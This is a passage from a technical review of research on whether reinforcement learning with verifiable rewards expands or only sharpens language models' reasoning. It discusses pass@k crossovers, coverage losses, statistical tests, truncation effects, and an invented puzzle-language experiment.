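| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new problems. Much of the late improvement was therefore specific to the training problems. At 128 problems per step, the full run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Pass@256 on the new problems fell by 4.4 points between steps 150 and 450, which was most of its decline over the full run.

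Other runs show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set and tested it on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at the fifth pass would have avoided that fall, with pass@1 only 0.4 percentage points lower.

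### Could the base model already write the RL model's solutions?

Besides crossing curves, the sharpening view implies that the problems the RL-trained model solves are a subset of those the base model solves, and that the base model can produce the same kind of reasoning.

Yue and colleagues list the AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained version each solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of the 30, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved. For one block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including just one that the starting model had not solved. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron had reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems on which its starting model, a distilled 7B Qwen, had failed 64 times. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three of the four within 1,024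 attempts and the last after 5,120.

They also read solutions by hand to check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. For each model, they took the GSM8K problems that it solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. The base model had valid reasoning for five of its six hardest solved problems, not counting one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The AIME sample is tiny, but in it the base model showed no sign of relying on guessing more than the RL-trained model.

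The evidence that the base model could have written the RL-trained model's actual solutions is weaker. Yue and colleagues measured it with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | everything before it) ), with the sum running over the T tokens of the answer

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The base model had about the same perplexity on the RL-trained model's answers as on the more predictable of its own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL-trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. But the test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

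Averaging over tokens can also hide the steps that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten crucial tokens, each of which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base model. Compared with a text in which those ten tokens were certain, the perplexity is only 7% higher, yet the answer is 10³⁰ times less likely. A low perplexity therefore shows that the RL-trained model's writing is typical of the base model, but not that the base model would ever produce all ten crucial tokens in the same answer.

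### What ideal RL would do to a success rate

A simple theory predicts sharpening, but it does not predict that any problem should be lost. Many RL methods try to earn a high reward without moving far from the base model. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model, as measured by the KL divergence. The best possible solution has a standard form, for which *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives a short proof. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

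With RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies every correct answer by exp(1/β) and every wrong one by 1. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the trained model's probability p* satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

The odds of success grow by the same factor on every problem. At β = 0.25, that factor is e⁴, or about 54.6. A 2% success rate has odds of 0.0204, which rise to 1.11, or a success rate of about 53%. A rate of 50% becomes 98%. A rate of one in a million rises only to about one in 18,000, and a rate of zero does not change.

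This is pure sharpening. Wu and colleagues prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that the ideal update leaves the proportions among the correct answers unchanged, so it does not favour one correct method over another. They also prove that it can't lower pass@k for any k, because it raises every success rate strictly between 0 and 1. In the two-problem example, ideal training at β = 0.25 would give success rates of 98% and 53%, and the RL-trained model would do better than the base model at every number of attempts. If a model stops solving a problem after RL that the base model could solve, the cause must be a departure from this ideal.

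Actual training is often far from the ideal. Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their six-algorithm comparison, as many developers do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without this penalty (β = 0), the objective does not refer to the base model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting.

But when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty (β = 0.001), pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. At that setting, the formula multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which would turn almost any nonzero success rate into near certainty. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but the trained models were far from reliably solving every problem the base model could solve. The problems they lost must have depended on how training proceeded, since the best solution to the objective would have lost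 none.

### Why training loses problems

RL-trained models lose coverage partly because training samples so few answers to each problem. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and draws eight answers, there is an 85% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. A problem the model solves half the time almost always produces a mixture of right and wrong answers, so it keeps changing the weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses fall mainly on problems like the 2% one, which the base model rarely solves. Its explanation is that the model can settle on a wrong approach before training has sampled the rare correct one. Problems that the base model practically never solves have little coverage to lose.

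All problems share the same weights, so what the model learns from one changes its answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. After a small training step on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

η · K · A

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of answer y, and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the weights. Rewarding y makes y′ more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative, even when y′ is correct. Nguyen and colleagues call the harmful case negative interference.

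Computing K directly for a large model takes too much computation, so the researchers tracked the probabilities of correct answers that the base model had written earlier. These probabilities kept falling with training. This doesn't necessarily mean the model lost an ability, because it may have started to write its solutions differently. However, across checkpoints, larger falls in these probabilities were associated with larger drops in pass@128.

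They also found a concrete example in Qwen2.5-Math, which sometimes solves problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in prose. Prose worked better on the training problems, while code worked better on Minerva. During RL the model began to use prose more often everywhere, including on Minerva, where its coverage then fell. When trained with the random rewards described earlier, models from the same family had instead used code more often.

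Penalising wrong answers can also do harm. Nguyen and colleagues show that when training makes a wrong answer less likely, most of the probability it loses tends to go to whatever was already most likely, which may be another wrong answer. The usual safeguards do little to prevent this. GRPO's limit on update size applies only to answers in the current batch, not to answers to other problems. The usual KL penalty averages over what the trained model writes, so an answer it no longer writes contributes almost nothing to the penalty.

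A simpler explanation would be that RL makes a model less random, so its repeated attempts are more alike. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. More varied token choices also do not guarantee more varied answers. Wu and colleagues found that one RL-trained model, ProRL-1.5B, had more varied token choices than its starting model (average entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52) but much less varied final answers (entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66).

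If these training details cause the losses, a different training method should reduce them. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's greedy answer was wrong, and penalized forgetting the base model's own answers. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on three models and four mathematics benchmarks, using 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem. GRPO outperformed the starting model in 2 of the 12 comparisons, and the new method did so in 9. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%, while the new method raised it to 71.7%. Both reached a pass@1 of about 30%.

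Chen and colleagues used the formula for pass@k to arrive at a similar remedy, which is to update the model only on problems with no success in eight samples. Raising a success rate p by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that amount. At k = 256 this is practically zero once p reaches 1 in 8, the lowest nonzero rate that eight samples can show. Further training on such a problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still hurt performance on other problems. With the remedy, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. So standard RLVR often lowers pass@k, but RLVR doesn't have to lower it.

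### Counting gains and losses

A pass@k score shows only the net effect of training. If a model learns to solve ten problems but stops solving ten others, its score stays the same. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues therefore sort problems into four groups: kept (both models solve it at least once), gained (only the RL-trained model does), lost (only the starting model does) and unsolved (neither does).

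They applied this to mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem for most models. For OLMo-2-1B, they used only mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each.

| RL-trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
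| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All five models had already been fine-tuned before RL. ProRL, AceReason and Skywork began as Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table therefore shows what RL adds to or removes from a model with some post-training, rather than a base model.

Every model lost more problems than it gained, but the imbalance varied widely. ProRL lost 175 and gained 48, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 23 and gained 16 out of 2,950 problems. Some turnover would appear even if someone sampled the same model twice, because whether a rare success shows up in a given set of samples depends on chance.

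The starting models also solved far more problems than they failed, so RL training could lose more problems than it could gain. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 problems and failed 841. After RL, the model no longer solved 7% of the first group and newly solved 6% of the second. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the figures are 0.9% and 3.5%. These proportions look less one-sided than the raw counts, but the raw counts determine whether the starting model overtakes the RL-trained one.

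Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on types of puzzle that had appeared in its RL training. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On a hard version, the starting model solved 12% of puzzles in one attempt and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. This is the study's best example of sharpening, because RL cut the attempts needed from about two thousand to one or two without changing which puzzles the model could solve.

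Results on a different type of puzzle, counting animals' legs, resemble the two-problem example. ProRL solved 28% on one attempt and 30% on two, and was still at 30% after 1,024. The starting model rose from 4% to 40%. ProRL's flat curve means it solved most puzzles almost always or almost never. On another type, colouring networks of 20 points, ProRL solved 88% on one attempt and the starting model solved none. After 4,096 attempts, the starting model had solved 90% of the puzzles and ProRL had solved all of them. Wu and colleagues count this as a gain for RL, but the starting model's curve was still rising when they stopped sampling.

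Coverage can also rise and then fall within one training run. Wu and colleagues followed a distilled 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO training. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, its pass@256 was above the starting level at some intermediate checkpoints and below it at the end, so a comparison using only the final checkpoint would not show the rise. On OlympiadBench, gained problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while lost problems grew from 22 to 61.

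The evidence on model size is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' table, the 14B models lost the fewest problems, but they came from different developers with different training data. Nguyen and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math under one training method and generally found larger losses in the larger model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. This is only one run, and on a 30-problem test the drop in pass@64 would amount to one problem.

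In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment, which applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. They describe a first phase of "discovery", which expands what the model can solve, followed by a longer phase of sharpening within the new limits. The discovery phase does not fit the claim that RL generally narrows what a model can solve. It is compatible with a weaker form of the sharpening view, because they regard the abilities it unlocks as dormant in the base model.

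### Distillation raises the whole curve

To contrast RL with distillation, Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from it with RL, and with a version fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed well ahead of the base model at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher, while RLVR is limited to what the model already writes.

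The comparison shows that pass@k at large k can go up, so a limit of the test does not fully explain the flat or falling curves after RL. But the distilled model and Oat-Zero were trained on different problems and in different amounts. Wu and colleagues removed the difference in problems by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data set, DeepMath-103K. One copy was trained with SFT on the set's worked solutions, and the other with DAPO, an RL method that uses only the final answers. The table gives pass@256 for each.

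| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

With one attempt, the RL model beat the SFT model on several of these benchmarks, including Minerva (40.8% to 36.0%). With 256 attempts, the SFT model matched or beat the base model on all six benchmarks, while the RL model fell below the base model on four. The RL model beat the base model only on the two AIME sets, by one problem on one set and two on the other.

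Like RL, SFT lost some problems that the base model could solve. On OlympiadBench, SFT lost 25 problems and gained 49, while RL lost 61 and gained 25. SFT did better here, probably in part because the worked solutions showed the model methods that it seldom or never produced by itself.

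## Is the overtaking real, or produced by the way it is measured?

Pass@k gives credit for a correct final answer however the model reached it. If many of a base model's late successes come from faulty reasoning, the crossing curves are poor evidence about which problems it can solve. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter score to exclude such successes. They call it CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If D of G sampled solutions have both a correct answer and correct reasoning, the score for one problem is

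CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

This is the usual pass@k formula, with D in place of the number of correct answers.

### Grading the reasoning

Checking so many solutions by hand would have taken too long, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as a judge. It checked each solution three times for calculation errors, invalid logic, misused concepts and missing steps, giving a yes-or-no verdict each time. The researchers reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three.

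One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model solved most problems within a few attempts. RL did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because the RL training problems were all mathematics with integer answers, while Minerva includes physics and free-form answers.

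The paper's examples show how a wrong argument can earn credit. On an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which is not given, and still reached the correct answer, 480. On another problem, it wrote a faulty program and then stated that the output was 259, the correct answer.

Wen and colleagues also explain why RL might improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose a share c of the model's solutions have correct reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with probability β. With large groups of samples, the average GRPO advantages are

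correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If c is 30%, α is 90% and β is 10%, these come to about +1.18 and −0.51. GRPO therefore favours correct reasoning on average whenever α is larger than β. But a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one. In the researchers' own DAPO run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time after 180 steps, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of those solutions.

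A model's answers can also improve without its written reasoning improving. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that RLVR does not generally make a model's answer depend more on the reasoning it writes. The exceptions were tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On some tasks, cutting the reasoning short left the answer essentially unchanged.

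### How far the grading objection goes

The objection explains the crossings only if lucky answers make up much of the base model's lead at large k. Hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that they don't, since the checks found valid reasoning for most of the hardest problems that the base model solved. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports valid reasoning behind most correct answers in a random sample read by hand, particularly at larger k. Wen and colleagues give examples that show lucky answers occur, but they chose those examples for their flaws, so the examples can't show how common such answers are.

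Yue and colleagues also saw the curves cross on code, where lucky passes are rare. But the 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* concludes that RLVR can extend what a model can solve in both mathematics and code.

CoT-Pass@K also depends on a judge that can recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 correct solutions in four ways and giving the originals and the damaged copies to three judges, including the 8B model from the original study. The table shows how often each judge approved the reasoning, by majority vote over three checks.

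| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle altered | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer altered | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer altered everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, so they approved a wrong answer more often when the same wrong value appeared throughout. The original judge approved most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning agreed with them.

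A judge that misses one altered number might still detect a larger error, such as treating every rhombus as a square. The judges did reject many solutions by older models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, grading the reasoning lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 for newer ones. Taşaltı and colleagues leave open whether the original judge responds to the content of a solution or to its form. If form matters, the judge may score RL-trained models higher because they write tidier solutions. CoT-Pass@K is therefore good evidence that some of the base model's AIME successes are accidental, but weak evidence that the RL-trained model leads at every K.

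### Why separate error bars cannot establish a crossover

Even with perfect grading, two curves can cross by chance. Researchers who report uncertainty usually draw an error bar at each k, but a crossover requires the RL-trained model to be ahead at a small k and behind at a larger one. Anyone who looks along a whole curve also has many chances to find a dip, though these chances are not independent. The estimates at k = 50 and k = 51, for example, come from the same answers and are almost perfectly correlated.

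Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore puts a single band around the whole difference between the two curves:

1. For each problem, estimate pass@k for both models and subtract the starting model's score from the RL-trained model's. The average over all problems is the difference curve, D(k). Comparing the models on the same problems removes the variation that comes from how hard those problems are for both.
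2. Simulate chance variation by giving each problem a random weight, drawn from a normal distribution and kept the same at every k. Keeping the weight the same preserves the correlation between neighbouring values of k. Yang repeats this 4,000 times.
3. Find how many standard errors wide the band must be for 95% of the simulated curves to stay inside it at every k. In one of the main comparisons this was 2.55, against the usual 1.96 for a single k.
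4. Accept a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

Yang applied this test to nine public RL-trained models, using 1,000 problems and limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The curves visibly crossed for six of the nine models, but only one crossover met the standard. It was for a 7B model from SimpleRL-Zoo, a family trained with one RL recipe from several base models. The band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 points. Even this crossover no longer met the standard after a correction for the number of models tested. Four of the nine models, including the SimpleRL-Zoo model, were among those Yue and colleagues had used as evidence for sharpening.

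A crossover that fails the test may still be real, because 1,000 problems are too few to detect a small one reliably. For ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated from simulations that a real crossover of the observed size would pass only 14% of the time, even with 256 answers per problem from each model. Adding problems helps much more than adding answers to the same problems, because a late loss typically comes from a few per cent of the problems. For another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the test would detect the late loss 88% of the time with about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time with the same number of answers spread over 1,000.

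### Answers that run out of room

An evaluator has to limit the length of an answer, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its result gets no credit. The limit can affect the two models very differently. The next table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead on one attempt | DeepScaleR's lead at the largest k | Supported crossover? |
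|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | No |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |

Doubling the limit from 8,000 tokens for both models cut DeepScaleR's lead by more than half. The shorter limit had handicapped the starting model and hidden the crossover. In a test on code, a 2,000-token limit instead handicapped the two RL-trained models. It cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with 50% of the starting model's, and they scored below the starting model at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, both RL-trained models scored higher than the starting model on the first attempt and showed no loss that the data supported.

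Truncation is unlikely to explain the crossings that Yue and colleagues found with the larger Qwen2.5 base models. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens for most answers, and in Yang's tests the 7B, 14B and 32B models reached an 8,000-token limit in at most 2% of answers. Raising the limit does not always help. The small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens and 77% within 32,000, because it rarely stops.

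### Two crossovers that hold up

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and chose the analysis before sampling. Each model answered every problem 128 times, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. All the starting models had already been fine-tuned.

| RL-trained model | Lead on one attempt | Lead at k = 128 | Problems gained | Problems lost | First falls behind (95% range) |
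|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 12 | 33 | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 11 | 33 | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 22 | 14 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 21 | 22 | No supported loss |

The two 1.5B models show real crossovers. Their starting model hit the length limit in 7.8% of its answers, which could have exaggerated their early lead. But DeepScaleR's crossover would still be supported even if up to 83% of the failed answers that were cut short had turned out correct.

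The 7B results show that a crossover does not always happen within 128 attempts, but one could still happen with more attempts or on other tasks, where Wu and colleagues counted net losses for both models.

### Equally hard problems can go opposite ways

In Yang's data, RL had opposite effects on two AIME 2024 problems that were equally hard for ProRL's starting model. The starting model solved each of them 14 times in 128. After RL, the model solved one 105 times and the other not once. The difference is not sampling noise, because it appeared in both halves of the new answers when Yang divided them. The first problem had 53 and 52 successes out of 64, and the second had none. These results do not fit the explanation that a crossover occurs because RL improves performance on easy problems and worsens it on hard ones.

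If the new success rate depended only on the old one, any deviation from the common trend in one half of the answers would be noise and would not reappear in the other half. In all 20 comparisons that Yang ran, the deviations reappeared far more consistently than expected by chance. The comparisons included code and base models from outside the Qwen family.

One explanation is the way a model's wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 11% of the time. On the first, its errors are spread over 89 wrong answers at 1% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 80% and nine others have 1% each. If training exaggerates the model's existing preferences by squaring every probability and rescaling, the correct answer rises to about 58% on the first problem and falls to about 2% on the second. Rewarding correct answers works against this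 fall, but has little effect if the correct answer seldom appears in training.

Another explanation is that problems share methods, as with the prose and code that competed in Qwen2.5-Math. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if different problems depend on sufficiently exclusive strategies, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. This loss is avoidable if one strategy is best for every problem. Even when it is unavoidable, a loss on one problem doesn't necessarily make the overall curves cross.

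### Why spread lowers pass@k

The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the success rate after RL. For k of 2 or more, this is a convex function of q: it falls steeply near zero and then flattens out. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

average of (1 − q)ᵏ ≥ (1 − average of q)ᵏ

When success rates differ between problems, the inequality is strict. For the same average success rate, this variation therefore raises the average chance that all k attempts fail, which lowers pass@k.

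For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and RL raises its success rate on one to 5% and lowers it on the other to zero. The average success rate then rises from 1% to 2.5%.

| Attempts | Before RL: 1% and 1% | After RL: 5% and 0% | If RL had given 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 48.1% | 80.2% |
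| 256 | 92.4% | 50.0% | 99.8% |

The average success rate has more than doubled, but pass@256 has almost halved. If both problems had improved equally, the RL-trained model would have stayed ahead.

Yang did the same calculation with distributions fitted to the real results. Giving every problem the average outcome for its initial difficulty removed ProRL's crossover and moved DeepScaleR's from 23 attempts to 51. RL raised the average success rate at nearly every level of initial difficulty. The RL models fell behind at high numbers of attempts because their success rates on a minority of problems dropped to zero or close to it.

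### Problems stuck on one wrong answer

DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 problems, or 3.1%. In other comparisons where the curves crossed, the share was about 2%. Yang shows that the crossovers disappear when these problems are removed, but this is partly arithmetic, because at k = 128 removing every lost problem leaves only the gains. Some of the losses are due to chance, since a problem with a steady success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of showing no success in 128 new attempts. Chance creates gains as well as losses, so the net loss of 21 or 22 problems is more reliable than the count of 33.

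The models' answers are better evidence that something had changed. Over 99% of the answers to the lost problems ended normally with a stated result, and a second check found no correct answers that the grader had missed. On a typical lost problem, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the attempts, compared with about a third on similarly hard problems that the model could still solve. In about half of the cases Yang checked for DeepScaleR, this wrong answer was also the starting model's most common one.

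One lost problem asks for the volume left in a cube with sides of length 1 after removing a region around each corner. Each region has a volume of 9/250, so subtracting eight of them leaves 89/125. But neighbouring regions overlap slightly, so the correct answer is 179/250. The starting model reached this answer once in 128 attempts, and that solution handled the overlaps correctly. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of its 128 attempts. One of its solutions identified a point that belonged to two regions but then concluded that the regions did not overlap.

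Yang also sampled ProRL many more times on 22 problems it had lost in an earlier test with a 16,000-token limit. On 13 of them, it still had no success after 4,352 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For nine problems, Yang then gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model. None of the continuations were correct with openings of up to 128 tokens, 2.3% were correct with 2,048 tokens, and 17.2% were correct with 4,096. ProRL often failed even when given most of a correct solution, whereas a two-token opening had been enough to bring out Olmo-3's ability.

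### GRPO and fine-tuning from the same base model

For a more controlled comparison, Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems, with different group sizes or a weaker KL penalty. The fifth used SFT on the 1,405 of those problems that came with worked solutions. Yang tested all five on 3,000 other problems with 256 answers per problem, then on the 700 hardest with 4,096 new answers per problem.

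All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at between 178 and 234 attempts. At k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, while the SFT model was 24 problems ahead. The SFT model's band stayed above zero at every k. Only the GRPO model with groups of eight had a crossover that met the full standard, with the first loss somewhere between 95 and 791 attempts. All four GRPO bands included zero at k = 4,096, so the best estimate is that these models were still behind, but this is not established.

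The methods may have diverged because GRPO narrowed the range of answers more than SFT did. Over 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers, compared with 8.6 after SFT and between 4.0 and 4.4 after GRPO. On one probability problem, the base model found the correct bound once in 256 attempts, and the SFT model found it 39 times. None of the four GRPO models found it, and all four gave the same wrong answer in over 80% of attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because only SFT trained on worked solutions.

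The experiment also shows why claims about thousands of attempts need thousands of samples. From the first 256 answers per problem, Yang's fitted model predicted that one GRPO version would be ahead at k = 4,096 and the SFT version behind. The reverse happened in both cases, although the results lay within the predictions' wide error ranges. With 256 samples, it is hard to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, but over 4,096 attempts the first makes success almost certain and the second gives only a 4% chance.

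### Which parts of the sharpening claim survive

The claim that RL mainly makes existing successes more common fits the controlled runs well. The GRPO model with groups of eight led the base model by 23 points on one attempt, but its lead almost vanished by about 32 attempts. Most of its first-attempt gain therefore came from problems the base model could already solve within a few dozen attempts. The claim that RL can make a model unable to solve problems it used to solve also still holds, although the net losses in Yang's supported cases are about 2 points or less.

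The evidence does not show that the starting model always overtakes, or that RL worsens performance on hard problems as a group. A crossover also does not show that RL added nothing. In the 1,060-problem test, each RL-trained model solved between 11 and 22 problems that its starting model had failed 128 times. Some of these gains will be luck, because a model can fail 128 times on a problem it occasionally solves. To find out whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, researchers need tasks on which they can rule out such rare successes much more firmly.

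## Can RL teach a model to solve problems its starting model never solves?

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer fails, because all the answers get the same score. More sampling helps only if successes are not too rare. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and GRPO samples 16 answers each time it comes up, the problem would have to come up more than 4,000 times for an even chance of at least one success.

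This argument applies to a single problem with an all-or-nothing reward. RL could still teach a model to solve a problem it never solved before training if the reward gave partial credit for failed answers, or if practice on problems it sometimes solves taught it something that also works on the ones it never solves. To test both possibilities, researchers need tasks that the starting model practically never solves and cannot have seen in pretraining, so they have mostly invented their own. "Never" here means not once in some number of attempts.

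### An invented puzzle language

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks. Some of the tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. One kind of machine removes the first symbol and sends the robot down a path that depends on the symbol's colour, and another kind adds a symbol to the end of the tape. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

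In the main experiment, the factory had to accept a robot only if its tape contained a given pattern, such as one blue symbol followed by three reds. The experiment used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was already post-trained, and it solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. That makes 12,800 failures on the test puzzles, so its average success rate on them was probably below about 1 in 4,300.

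GRPO made no progress from this starting point when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. They first rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. The average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
2. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. After that, the success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

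They call the jump "grokking", a term for a network that suddenly generalises after a long time without visible progress.

The model probably wrote some correct programs during the 450 steps that look empty. Each step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, a correct program would appear about once every 13 steps, and GRPO strongly reinforces such rare successes. In another run, the researchers saved correct programs and added them back when the same puzzle recurred, and the jump came earlier. The second stage therefore looks like ordinary sharpening of very rare successes. The first stage got the model to the point where such successes occurred at all, which all-or-nothing GRPO could not do.

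### What the partial credit supplied

Scoring programs by the share of tests they pass shows which of two failed programs is closer to working, without giving the model a worked solution. A pass-or-fail reward would not provide that information about the puzzle. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward cannot start from zero successes, and it shows that a more informative reward can overcome this problem.

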